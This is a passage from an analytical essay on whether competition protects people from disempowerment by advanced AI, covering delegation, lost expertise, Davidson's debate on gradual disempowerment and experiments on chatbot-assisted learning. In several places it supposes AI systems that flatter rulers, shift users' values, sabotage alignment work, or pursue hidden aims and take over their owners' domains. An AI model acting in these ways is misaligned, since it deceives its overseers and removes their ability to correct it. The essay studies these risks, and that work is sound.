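Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. Surveillance could reveal nearly every threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could make an armed uprising hopeless. A regime that bought off its population under threat could also return to repression once the threat passed.

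The same LessWrong reader pointed out that *The Intelligence Curse* appears to assume a stable balance among a handful of actors with roughly equal AI. This strong assumption would fail if one developer or state pulled ahead. But the central argument about incentives doesn't depend on it, because one owner of all the world's AI would have no more use for an educated workforce than five owners would.

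### The same ruler with rivals and without

To separate the effect of rivals from the effect of AI, consider a ruler who cares only about wealth and staying in power.

| | The ruler still needs people | AI has replaced them |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbours | Strong reason to invest in people, because neglecting them weakens the state | Spending on people uses resources that could go to defence |
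| No rival states | Some reason to invest, because people still supply taxes and guards | Little selfish reason to invest, but no foreign penalty for doing so |

When AI replaces people, the ruler loses a reason to invest in them, whether or not he has neighbours to compete with. Carvalho similarly separates the effects of AI that depend on competition from those that do not. He describes three ways AI could upset society, and only one, the concentration of economic power, depends on how well the leading AI companies are protected from competitors. Another is the breakdown of mutual dependence between owners and workers, after which Carvalho expects elites to have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income.

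Drago and Laine warn that a state that taxed AI to fund a basic income could fall behind states that did not. Duvenaud told Wiblin that competitive pressure would force any party that won power to disempower the population, whatever it had promised. Voters could keep electing politicians who wanted to keep humans in charge, but none would find a workable way to do it.

His account of civil liberties depends less on foreign rivals than this suggests. He argues that governments can tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people had nothing else to do, a government might feel it had to restrict protest to survive. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since they would no longer need to get to work. Both points apply equally to a world government. Foreign rivalry adds to the pressure because a neighbour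 that has already restricted protest may be able to act faster and with fewer resources.

Carvalho mentions Japan's samurai as a group that lost its usefulness in this way. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, samurai who had trained for years with the sword were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles, and their social position and traditions soon disappeared. Fear of Western powers gave Japan's new government a reason to replace them quickly, but a government with no enemies abroad might also have preferred cheap conscripts to a privileged warrior class. The rifles that made samurai dispensable also made peasants more valuable to the state, whereas autonomous weapons might let the state do without either group.

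### Customs that ruin the people who hold them

Rivalry between communities may also have limited harmful customs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that communities with such customs tended to lose out to others. A village that forbade its members to store grain, for instance, would suffer more than its neighbours after a bad harvest. Its people might copy the neighbours, move in with them or starve, and in each case the custom would become rarer, even if nobody understood why it was harmful.

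The economist Robin Hanson argues that this process has weakened, and he calls the result "cultural drift". A few centuries ago, the world had many small peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often destroyed those whose customs served them badly. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of them into a few enormous cultures that copy one another, and wealth and peace let these cultures survive mistakes that would have ruined a village. Customs also change faster now. He expects harmful customs to accumulate because there are more changes and less selection among them. His main example is the fall in birth rates.

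A single world authority would be the extreme case. Suppose AI companions gradually replaced most friendships, and people became lonelier over two generations. In a divided world, a country that had restricted the companions might be visibly happier or more stable, and others could imitate it. Under one authority with one set of rules, people everywhere would have the same companions and be similarly lonely, and they might well think this was normal. The reliance on companions would end only if someone recognised the harm and had the power to act.

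However, selection between communities protects human welfare poorly, because it favours customs that help a community survive and spread. These can include raiding neighbours and enslaving captives. Selection can also work against customs that benefit people. With falling birth rates, for example, having fewer children may suit the people who choose it even as their culture shrinks.

AI could weaken the remaining connection between a community's success and the welfare of its members. If machines did the work and the fighting, a community could adopt customs that made its people miserable and still defeat its neighbours. Rivalry might then spread those customs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives one mechanism. AI-enabled technologies could make blackmail and extortion much easier, and callous groups would gain more from this because a group that values many human lives,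 including those of its own members, cannot credibly threaten to destroy them.

A world authority could preserve some variety by letting regions follow different rules and people move between them. It would then have to decide which experiments had failed, a decision nobody had to make for the village without grain stores. It might also be tempted to shut down experiments that made its rules look bad.

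### Nowhere else to go

Being able to leave protects people in markets too. Drago and Laine explain Silicon Valley's high salaries, free meals and laundry services by competition for skilled workers. A company laundry adds little revenue, but it might stop an engineer from joining a competitor. If one company were the only possible employer of such engineers, it could close the laundry and probably cut their pay.

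Users of AI would face the same problem if one developer dominated the market. If its system became expensive or gave advice that favoured the developer, they could complain but not switch. Carvalho argues that the stakes would be unusually high because AI is an input into so many kinds of work. The leading companies would control a large part of the world's "cognitive labor force" and could serve customers anywhere without moving their operations.

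He describes how such concentration could come about:

1. Governments want economic growth and fear losing to foreign rivals, so they give AI companies a separate and more lenient set of laws.
2. These advantages help the companies buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics, and a large part of the world economy becomes part of theirs.
3. Because AI matters for national security, the companies turn into partnerships with the state, mainly in the United States and China.
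4. They can then deny essential AI services to firms they dislike, or to whole countries, which Carvalho compares to a national strike.

Competition between states therefore helps end competition between companies in this scenario. An agreement between the United States and China might weaken the case for lenient laws and so leave more developers in the market. Merging the developers into one project would leave only one, even if the states did it for safety.

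Carvalho regards competition policy as a critical remedy and acknowledges that the scenario depends on how easily and cheaply other companies can catch up with the leading models. But having several suppliers would protect only people who had money to spend elsewhere. A seller may lose little when a customer who has lost her wages to automation leaves.

Competition among several developers may also make AI less safe. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn of firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. In the model, competition may lead firms to sacrifice safety for speed. A regulator could perhaps avoid this trade-off by allowing only one developer but requiring it to serve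 every customer on equal terms, as many countries require of electricity networks. This would work only if the regulator were strong enough to overrule the developer, and under a single controller, the regulator and developer might be the same body.

People can leave governments as well as companies. A dissident who flees a dictatorship needs a country that will take her in, and rival governments sometimes do so because it embarrasses the dictator. If one controller governed the whole world, she would have nowhere to go.

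### When rivalry favours unequal states

Morgan MacInnes and colleagues think rivalry between states protects people much less reliably. In *Anarchy as Architect*, an article in International Studies Quarterly (2024), they argue that competitive pressure strongly influences how far states support human flourishing, and that this influence can be harmful. ("Anarchy" here means the absence of any authority above the states.) Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". Even a technology that seems beneficial may reduce well-being if it makes unequal states more competitive.

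Early states needed labour and often had rivals, but a ruler who needs labour can get it by force. Archaeologists have found huge numbers of small bowls around Uruk, one of the first cities, and many suspect that officials used them to ration grain to forced labourers. Some small states, such as those of ancient Greece, later had notable democratic elements, but they tended to lose them when they expanded or fell under the influence of larger states. For most of recorded history, rulers had rivals and needed people, yet few granted anything like modern political rights.

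This is a serious problem for any claim that rivalry alone protects people. Duvenaud's account is consistent with it, because he ties democracy to a period when educated and fairly free citizens made a state stronger. Duvenaud and MacInnes et al. agree that rivalry rewards whatever makes a state effective. Whether this is good for people depends largely on technology. Grain agriculture may have favoured rulers who could command forced labour, and industry may have favoured those who built schools. If AI replaces educated workers, rivalry could favour the states that spend least on them.

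So competition between states, which protected people in the industrial age, might stop protecting them or even harm them as AI improves. People who want to keep rival states as a safeguard have to explain why a world of automated armies would be more like the nineteenth century than like Uruk.

### Could a secure ruler be generous?

If rivalry puts generous rulers at a disadvantage, a ruler without rivals might be freer to be generous. Economists have made a similar argument about research. According to Noema's *The Progress Paradox*, John Kenneth Galbraith taught in the 1950s that firms in highly competitive markets invest little or nothing in research, because competition leaves them with too little profit to pay for it. A firm with a secure market position can fund a laboratory. Similarly, a world authority with no rivals could pay for pensions and human judges, and could reserve land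 for people even where automated industry would use it more profitably.

The analogy explains how a secure ruler could be generous, but not why he would want to be. A firm usually funds a laboratory because it hopes to profit eventually, while a ruler who no longer needs people can expect little in return for supporting them.

Still, the generosity might be very cheap. Duvenaud imagines a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's. If a state now spends a fifth of its national income on its population, the same spending would take only 0.2% of income after the economy grew a hundredfold. A ruler with very little goodwill might pay that, but a state with rivals probably could too, since 0.2% would rarely decide a war. In an economy that large, removing competition might make little difference to whether people could live comfortably.

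The difference could become important later. Duvenaud expects a possibly long period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps growing. After enough growth, something people need, perhaps land or energy, becomes scarce. Leaving an acre to one family then means giving up whatever machines could have produced there, and Duvenaud suggests that the government or the rest of the economy might come to view the family's way of life as "criminally decadent". States in a close contest would find it hard to leave the family its acre, while a secure ruler could do so indefinitely unless he wanted the land for something else.

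The ruler might not feel secure, however. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. The technology moves easily across borders, and even the harshest regime cannot threaten an AI agent into confessing or complying as it can threaten a person. Automation would also increase the number of redundant and disaffected citizens. A world authority would have no foreign government to worry about, but it would still have the disaffected citizens. Fear of them might lead it to spend generously, as in Oman, or to invest in better surveillance. (Whether it would also lose control of its own AI is a separate matter.)

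Even a reliably generous ruler would leave people with little influence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if the United States won a race to artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), its liberal democracy would probably not survive the resulting concentration of power. If nothing could effectively limit this power, the best case might be "enlightened despotism". The despot's subjects could be safe and rich but would have no way to correct his mistakes or choose his successor. A secure and generous ruler could therefore prevent absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure even their basic needs, while making relative disempowerment nearly complete.

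### What would decide between these arguments

How people fare after competition ends depends largely on when it ends. If states agreed to limit AI while they still needed workers and soldiers, people could use that leverage to demand lasting rights. If competition ended only after AI had replaced them, they would have to rely on the goodwill of whoever was in charge. Similarly, Norway had strong institutions before it had oil, so its citizens did not have to win them from a government that could already manage without their taxes.

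It also matters whether people can restrain a government without help from its rivals. In *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2017) model a continuing contest between the state and civil society, which represents citizens outside the elite. They conclude that states in such a contest develop more capacity than despotic states that dominate their societies. If this held for a world government, its citizens could partly replace foreign rivals, and a wise government might even welcome the contest. But the contest lasts only while both sides are strong. If nobody needed citizens' labour, their strikes would have little effect, though they would have more free time to organise and could use AI to help them.

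Whether competition protects people also depends on what the rivals are competing for. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes non-coercive competition as historically a major force for human progress, but warns that it could also push societies to hand valuable functions over to AI. Two countries that compete for residents have a reason to treat them well if the residents can move and bring something of value with them. If the countries compete through automated armies, residents are mostly an expense. An agreement that ended the military contest but left people free to move between countries might therefore keep much of the protection and remove much of the danger.

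Rentier states offer a partial test. If those with dangerous neighbours treated their people better than safer states that were equally rich and similarly governed, rivalry would seem to protect people even when the state does not need their taxes. If the safer states were more generous, this would support the argument about secure rulers. No difference would suggest that the state's dependence on its people matters more than rivalry. But even the richest oil states need human soldiers and officials, so they cannot show how a ruler would behave if he needed nobody.

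## Theory: delegation and lost understanding under a single controller

A ruler who no longer needed people would still face far more decisions than he could make himself. He would leave most of them to AI systems, as rulers have always left most decisions to officials. Even without a rival, he could lose control of what he delegated through convenience and neglect. The arguments about rivalry mostly assume that he would stay in charge of it.

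### How delegation could end in lost control

A hypothetical world authority has only one water office, so no competitor can outperform it. The office's 200 engineers decide every day how much water to release from each reservoir.

1. *Delegation saves effort.* The office installs an AI system that proposes the day's releases. The proposals are good, and the engineers, who found the work tedious, accept nearly all of them.
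2. *Fewer people practise.* When engineers retire, the office replaces only some of them. New recruits learn to run the system, not to calculate a release.
3. *Fewer people can check.* Twenty years later, perhaps five people could tell whether a proposal was unwise.
4. *Review becomes a formality.* The rules still require an engineer's signature. But an engineer who can't suggest anything better has little reason to withhold it, and if she refuses and a town floods, she will get the blame.
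5. *Taking the task back grows costly.* The office would have to train engineers for years and put up with worse decisions while they learned.
6. *Aims drift unnoticed.* The authority wanted to balance the needs of farms, towns and fisheries. The system receives precise data on crops and poor data on fish, so its releases slowly come to favour farms. No official chose this, and nobody in the office knows enough to notice.

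Some of these steps follow almost automatically from the one before, while others are claims about how people and organisations behave, which could be false.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation saves effort | Empirical: the system must work well, and people must be willing to let go | A system that needs constant correction, or staff who want to keep the task |
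| Fewer people practise | Follows from delegation unless somebody pays for practice | Regular drills, or a share of the work reserved for people |
| Fewer people can check | Empirical: skills must fade, and checking must require those skills | Results that are easy to check, or independent tools for checking them |
| Review becomes a formality | Empirical: reviewers must stop looking closely | Deliberate errors that test the reviewers, and rewards for justified refusals |
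| Taking the task back grows costly | Follows from the loss of skilled staff, but the size of the cost is empirical | Reserve staff, or a second system from a different source |
| Aims drift unnoticed | Empirical, and the least certain | Outside measurement of results, and complaints that reach someone with power |

Experiments and systems already in use bear on several of these claims, but the argument also has gaps that are visible without any data. One is that checking a task can be much easier than doing it. Anyone can see that a reservoir has overflowed, and a farmer doesn't have to understand the software to know that his field is dry. The argument is more convincing for decisions whose effects are slow and spread thinly, such as a thirty-year plan for groundwater, because by the time the results are visible, the people who could have explained them may have retired.

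Delegation alone also doesn't show that people have permanently lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement. It argues that separate evidence is needed to show that handing over authority has led to a loss of influence, and that the lost influence can't be restored. The water office could reach the stage of empty signatures and still recover if the authority noticed and paid for training. It could also lose control of its dams while the authority kept control of everything else. People would lose control of their society only if they lost control in many important fields.

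A single controller could adopt every remedy in the table without falling behind a rival. But the water office still has a limited budget, and the training looks like a waste of money every year the system works.

### Ends that change to suit the means

The idea that people can be formally in charge of machinery they no longer direct is much older than modern AI. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed asking "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?". He wanted to know whether an advanced technological society operates under requirements that hold "regardless of the specific character of the men who ostensibly hold power" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*).

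Winner's main mechanism is *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have. A wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and then a practical need for roads and fuel. His example from education is the computer-scored College Board test, which was meant to measure how well schools taught but also changed what they taught. American high-school seniors often spent most of their time preparing for the kinds of question likely to appear on it. The multiple-choice questions did not measure writing, and people worried that basic writing skills were deteriorating as a result.

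According to Winner, reverse adaptation in large organisations arises from the need for certainty. A telephone network or an arms programme depends on so many parts that its managers can't leave supplies or demand to chance. They plan, and try to control whatever could upset the plan. Eventually they try to control the people who set the organisation's goals, since a new goal from outside can upset a plan as badly as a missing part.

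He describes five forms that this can take:

- Managers free themselves from the market. They buy their suppliers, use their size to dictate prices, or sign long contracts, preferably with the state.
- They gain influence over the politicians and regulators who are supposed to direct them. Winner thinks the best examples are public agencies, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers.
- They look for a new mission when the old one is complete. After the Moon landings, NASA proposed space shuttles, new aircraft and missions to Mars, and Winner saw the same argument behind each proposal, which was that nobody should break up the team.
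- They encourage the needs that they serve, through advertising and product design.
- They announce a threat or a shortage that only their own expansion can address. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis.

Almost none of this requires a competitor. The first form is a way of escaping competition, and the others work at least as well for an agency with no rivals, because nobody else has the data to contradict it. For example, a world authority's water office could announce a shortage and ask for more dams, and no other body could check whether the shortage was real. The exception is the military threat, which Winner says works best when defence establishments on two continents can each cite the other.

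Winner does not present any of this as a law. He grants that markets influence which inventions appear, and suggests only that they may not be decisive. He also says that the five forms are not universal and leaves open how much public spending they explain. His NASA example shows a limit to the process, since politicians still controlled the agency's money and it had to keep asking them for more. But if the politicians relied on the agency's own AI system to assess its requests, they would still control the money and have no independent reason to refuse.

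Winner also rejects the view, common among the writers he draws on, that advanced technology must end in one extremely powerful, centralised state. A single controller, such as a world authority with no rivals, might still consist of a water office, an energy office and a security office that each adjust the authority's goals to suit themselves. Winner writes that "in principle man is always at the control panel", but that the principle has less and less substance.

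People may not mind delegating to systems they don't understand. In a later book, *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner coined the phrase "technological somnambulism", which boundary 2 online explains as sleepwalking while technology reshapes the world. He attributes it partly to two beliefs he considers mistaken: technological determinism, and the view that technologies are neutral tools, so only their use matters. Someone who holds either belief has little reason to examine a new system before it becomes part of daily life.

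He had already described the loss of understanding in *Autonomous Technology*, in a passage reproduced in The Frailest Thing's *Technology Is A License To Forget*. He argues that people want a device to be useful without having to learn how it works, and he calls technology a "license to forget". He thinks this forgetting is the main source of people's passivity towards technology. For most of the devices he had in mind, forgetting was fairly safe. The owner of an electric typewriter didn't understand the power grid, but engineers at the power company did. Delegation to AI could be different because the specialists might forget too.

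### AI that serves people's wishes and weakens them

Aligned AI might prevent this, if people would rather stay capable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* that people do not, in the long run, want to be enfeebled, meaning so dependent on machines that they lose their own capabilities and autonomy. He criticises the standard way of designing AI, in which a machine pursues the objective it is given whether or not the result is good for anyone, and would have machines satisfy human preferences instead. Since people prefer not to be enfeebled, a machine that did this well would sometimes leave tasks to them so that they stayed capable.

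In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell adds that the machine should be uncertain about its true objective, which he expects to make it easier to control and more deferential. A system that is unsure what people want has a reason to ask them and accept correction.

This would address enfeeblement directly, but a single controller makes two difficulties worse. First, the controller might be happy for everyone else to be enfeebled, so it matters a great deal whose preferences the machines serve. Second, deference works only as well as the people correcting the machines. If the water office's system had paused to ask about fisheries in its first year, 200 engineers could have given a useful answer. After twenty years, the people it asked would have learned most of what they knew about rivers from the system itself.

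Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, generalise the second difficulty. They argue that a powerful AI system people use every day would shape their intentions, whereas most work on AI safety treats those intentions as an outside standard for judging the system's behaviour. A system built to give people what they want can succeed by changing the world or by changing what they want to something easier to provide. Mitelut and colleagues expect that changing people's wants will eventually be the simpler solution, so people would lose agency even if the system sought no power and made no technical error. By agency they mean the capacity to predict the results of one's actions and to change the world through them.

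They also argue that nothing in human biology or psychology protects us from this. The feeling of being in control is unreliable, because people can feel that they caused an outcome when they did not. For example, an official who approves every proposal may believe she is making the decisions.

Mitelut and colleagues support the argument with simulations in which truthful, non-coercive AI systems recommend actions to people. The systems use *temporal-difference learning*, which slightly revises the estimated value of each action after each outcome. Chance differences at the start can grow, since a system that happens to rate one option highly will recommend it more often and learn less about the others. When the systems could also affect what the simulated people valued, they changed those values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences.

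Simple arithmetic shows how that result could arise. Suppose a person's opinion moves one unit each day in a random direction because of friends, news and experience, and an AI system also pushes it by 0.05 units a day, always in the same direction. The random moves largely cancel out, so after 400 days they will typically have shifted the opinion by about 20 units, the square root of 400. The system's pushes add up, so they also shift it by 20 units. After 1,600 days, the random moves come to about 40 units and the system's pushes to 80. (These numbers are invented and do not come from the simulations.) The calculation assumes that nothing pulls the opinion back. If friends and experience tended to return it to where it started, the system's steady push would shift it only by a limited amount.

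One developer's system would push everyone in roughly the same direction. Systems from several developers might push in different directions, and people could at least compare experiences with someone who used another system. So a monopoly could make this kind of drift harder to detect, although the drift can happen without competition.

Mitelut and colleagues conclude that keeping people's agency must be a separate goal from satisfying their intentions, with a penalty for any loss. They also suggest fixed limits on how far AI systems may influence values. They reject the objection that aligned AI would already respect agency as an implicit part of what people want, because people's wishes at any moment may not include it. However, they think AI systems, not people, must increasingly judge whether an action preserves human agency. People would then be delegating this safeguard to AI too,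 and would need some way to check its judgements.

### A model of lost capacity

Other writers locate the problem in institutions. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, starts from governments' habit of focusing on visible crises and neglecting slower, larger risks. AI systems that select information to attract attention would strengthen this habit. Officials facing constant emergencies would see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and would hand more decisions to AI. Experts in prevention would leave or move to emergency work. Eventually nobody would have the knowledge or standing to challenge the systems' decisions, even though people still voted and parliaments still passed budgets. The systems would keep applying the values people held when they set them up.

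Sahoo puts the central step into a formula. Let *C* be people's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends, and *D* the share of decisions that they delegate. Then

*C* next year = *C* this year × (1 − *δD* − *αU*)

where *U* is 1 in a year when people do not use their capacity and 0 when they do. Sahoo sets *δ*, the yearly loss from delegation, at 8%, and *α*, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9%. A second equation makes *D* rise as *C* falls, so people who have lost some of their capacity delegate more and lose it faster.

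With complete delegation and no practice, *C* shrinks by 17% a year, and less than 4% remains after 18 years. If people delegate everything but keep practising, about 22% remains. In Sahoo's simulations, it takes about 18 years for capacity to fall too low for recovery to be feasible. Formal procedures for contesting decisions and rules that direct attention to the most consequential issues together delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38.

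The formula contains no rival firm or state, so the mechanism it describes could work under a single controller, but the formula is weak evidence that the mechanism is real. It has no term for training, so capacity can only fall or stay level, which makes the decline an assumption rather than a result. A controller who spent enough on training to restore each year's loss would stop the decline. The rates are also doubtful. Sahoo's source for a claim that cognitive skills fade by 10–20% a month is, judging by its title, a paper against the idea that verbal short-term memory decays with time.

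The proposed remedies don't depend on the numbers. Sahoo would give prevention agencies budgets that only a supermajority could change, and would reserve some major decisions for people because their ability to deliberate declines when they don't use it, not because they decide better. Sahoo also warns that a register of complaints can do harm if it reassures people that someone is listening while AI auditors reject nearly every complaint. These remedies would make government slower, which a single controller could tolerate.

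### Would the people in charge lose control too?

Even if the engineers and the public lost control, the head of the world authority might keep it. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the hypothesis either rely on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He can construct coherent scenarios in which all people lose power even though AI is aligned, but guesses that they are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

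His reasons mostly concern the people at the top, who would own the AI systems and receive the income that used to go to workers. They would have truthful assistants, more capable than any human adviser, which could warn them that their course led to disaster. They could also agree to stop, because there would be few of them, perhaps dozens of people heading a few states and companies. Davidson compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating once but loses if the others respond by cheating too, so cooperation can last.

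This argument becomes simpler and probably stronger under a single controller, because the controller has no rivals to reach an agreement with. It only has to learn of the danger and act on it.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI could be better in each respect. He compares human decision-makers in a world with such AI to a ten-year-old in charge of big decisions, and thinks that withholding control from aligned AI could be a grave mistake. His view fits Chin and colleagues' definition of control, under which a controller whose AI reliably achieved his goals would be in control even if he understood none of the details.

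This objection to treating lost understanding as lost control has force, but it depends on the AI serving people reliably. Someone who understands nothing about how his AI works can't tell whether a system that has served him so far will continue to. Davidson says he would want strong evidence of deep alignment before handing over to AI. People have to collect and judge that evidence while they still can, which is an argument for delaying delegation until they have it.

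Davidson also doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems could work on alignment at more than a hundred times human speed. Either they would be aligned well enough to make progress, with each improvement helping with the next, or they would sabotage the work, which is the more familiar problem of AI that seeks power. He allows for a third possibility, in which the systems neither sabotage the work nor care enough to do it well.

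### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson then makes the best case he can for the other side. In the version with imperfect alignment, people use AI systems that give them a small benefit while diverting more than 99% of the resources to the systems' own worthless ends. Those who profit come to believe this is fine. Some decide that AI deserves to inherit the future, and others that nothing beyond the next twenty years matters. Most people choose systems that play down the danger, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Governments can't make a binding agreement, because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to trust it.

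In Davidson's version with solved alignment, companies know how to build truthful AI but sell AI that flatters instead, because customers prefer to hear that they are right and truthful systems make the companies look bad. Eventually the companies' own staff have no truthful system to consult. A few people might still want one, but Davidson supposes that they would own less than 1% of the world's wealth and lose any vote. He found the scenario more persuasive than he had expected, but still not very likely. He argues that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check.

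Most of the first version needs competitors, since people accept the bad bargain to keep up with one another, but flattery doesn't. A ruler may enjoy hearing that he is right as much as any customer does, and the officials who train his AI may lose their jobs if it upsets him. In a market, anyone who distrusted a flattering system could look for another seller, but the ruler's officials might keep him from ever seeing an alternative.

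A reply under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes another route, in which a ruler knowingly agrees to hand over control. He might accept a bargain that makes him rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which his AI takes over his domain and does as it pleases. A truthful adviser could not prevent this, because the ruler already knows the outcome and doesn't care. The reply adds that other people would then have to make similar bargains to keep up. Competition would drive those later bargains, but the first ruler could accept his out of selfishness without it.

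### The King's officials

Davidson's argument assumes that AI systems would serve the particular people at the top. In the same discussion, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* denied this. He expects institutions to align AI with their own interests rather than those of their nominal heads, who he thinks often serve the institution more than they control it.

His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which he traces back to the customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. At first, the king had much say over what the collectors demanded, and he could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he no longer has much say over taxation. Similarly, an AI-run treasury could raise money in the name of the people or a president, even if they had little influence over how it was spent.

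He also told Davidson that if the US government's AI systems are aligned with the state in general, the humans in charge will end up approving whatever the systems propose. He said the alternative, aligning them with the president personally, would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to resist that.

Davidson asked in return why the heads of government would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. He also asked why systems that really served the state would not pursue its formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

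Another reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed. His son regained the throne with more restrictions, and opponents then overthrew James II and brought in a king who gave up most royal powers. After the American and French revolutions, British monarchs agreed to give up the rest, perhaps because they had seen that the alternative was revolution. By this analogy, AI would take over some countries violently and others would then surrender peacefully, which is not gradual disempowerment.

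The objection seems correct about how kings lost power, but the tax authority still shows that an organisation can continue for centuries, under the same name and with the same formal master, after the master has stopped directing it. Whether this requires a revolt is a separate question. A third commenter pointed out that medieval kings depended heavily on wealthy nobles even when their power was nominally complete, so their formal power had never matched their actual power very closely.

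A more serious problem with the example is that the king lost his power to other people. Parliament and its ministers, who took over the taxes, were his rivals, so he was never a single controller. The Crown therefore shows how one person can become a figurehead, but not how everyone can. That would require AI systems to take the ministers' place, with nobody able to dismiss them.

### Would people simply ask?

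Commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment* argued at length over whether people could keep their power by asking AI for advice. One expected people to ask their AI what would happen under each way of organising a government or company, and to reject any that would leave humans with no power. This requires AI that is aligned with individual people and gives honest advice, but it doesn't require anyone to be public-spirited. Directors, shareholders and presidents want to keep their own power, so selfishness should be enough to make them ask before their own organisations mislead them.

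Several replies relied on competition. One held that an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to consider advice will lose to one that lets its AI decide, since AI could simulate a meeting in seconds. Another predicted that if two teams competed for power and only one insisted on keeping its humans in charge, the other would win. The first commenter answered that an AI could pursue power for its humans just as effectively while still deferring to them about what the power was for. This dispute does not matter under a single controller, because people can take as long as they want to deliberate.

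Other replies would also apply to a single controller. The co-author asked who the "we" consulting the AI would be. He imagined an AI that agrees that humans are losing power and that only a massive reform of government would help. The AI then declines to advise the user further, because destabilising the government is illegal and government-aligned systems are monitoring it, and offers him help with his mental health. An ordinary citizen under a world authority could easily get such an answer, though the authority's head presumably would not.

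Another commenter doubted that AI could supply wisdom that its users lacked. People want to avoid trouble, keep their beliefs and not think too hard about unpleasant subjects. A system that respects those wishes follows their preferences, even if they end up miserable. Its developers could make it give more weight to what people would want on reflection, but then it would be changing people's minds for their own good, and they would not quite be in control. In a related comment under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, someone asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. AI good enough to run most of the economy might also be bad at predicting slow institutional change, since companies may have little reason to train it for that.

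In a world with many powerful people, it may not be a disaster if most of them never ask for advice, since those who do can protect their own share of influence and perhaps help the rest. But if a single controller fails to ask, or dislikes the answer, the good advice that everyone else receives makes little difference.

### What it would take for everyone to lose control

Whether a single controller also loses control therefore depends on what his AI serves and on what he does with its advice.

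| What the AI does | The controller asks for advice and can act on it | The controller does not ask, or cannot act |
|---|---|---|
| Serves his considered aims and answers truthfully | He keeps control, and other people have as much as he allows | He may still get what he wants, but can't tell whether this will last |
| Serves his wishes of the moment | He hears of the danger only if he wants to | He gradually loses control |
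| Serves the institution, not its head | He can redirect the AI if the institution's rules let him | He becomes a figurehead |
| Pursues other aims and hides this | He probably loses control, because the advice is false | He loses control |

In the first row, no amount of delegation disempowers everyone unless the controller knowingly gives control away. Davidson's view is strongest there, and the likely result is concentration of power. Everyone loses control only if the AI falls into one of the other rows and nobody is left who can correct it. The AI could follow every instruction and still serve the wrong thing, such as a department's targets or the ruler's mood, so it doesn't have to be hostile or seek power.

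*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* goes further and argues that humanity could lose control even if AI is aligned with its users and never disobeys, revolts or colludes. That argument relies on competition, but the commentary's doubts about human oversight rely on it less. It questions what oversight is worth when people know that they can't make good decisions, don't understand what is happening, and expect to be replaced if they slow things down. Someone in the water office could be in that position.

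The controller's form also matters. A dictator can order a halt by himself, but he is one person, and flattery can mislead him. A parliament will probably have some members who ask awkward questions, but it may need a majority to act, and by then the members may rely on the same AI to understand the problem. In either case, an order to stop is useful only if people can still do the work. If the world authority learned after forty years that AI was running its dams for the wrong purpose, it would have the right to take them back, but perhaps only five retired engineers would know how to run them.

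## Experiments on delegation, skill and the wish to keep control

Several steps in the water office's decline depend on how people behave: engineers hand over tedious work, recruits learn less once a system does the job, and reviewers stop looking closely. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested versions of each step on pupils, programmers and paid volunteers.

Records of real companies can't easily show why people delegate. A bank may automate its lending because the work is dull, because its managers trust the software or because another bank did it first, and all three look the same from outside. In most of the experiments, participants earn nothing by outperforming anyone. If they still hand over their work, they must have reasons other than competition, such as saving effort, trusting the system or preferring not to decide. Competition can still influence their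 choices, because participants bring habits from schools and labour markets where they do compete.

### Pupils with a chatbot

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how access to a chatbot affects students' learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey were split into three groups. One group practised mathematics with "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used "GPT Tutor", which included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and other traditional resources.

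An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the tutors covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. If the control group had earned a hypothetical 30 marks out of 100, the GPT Base group would have earned about 44 and the GPT Tutor group about 68. But when the researchers took the chatbots away, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had never had one.

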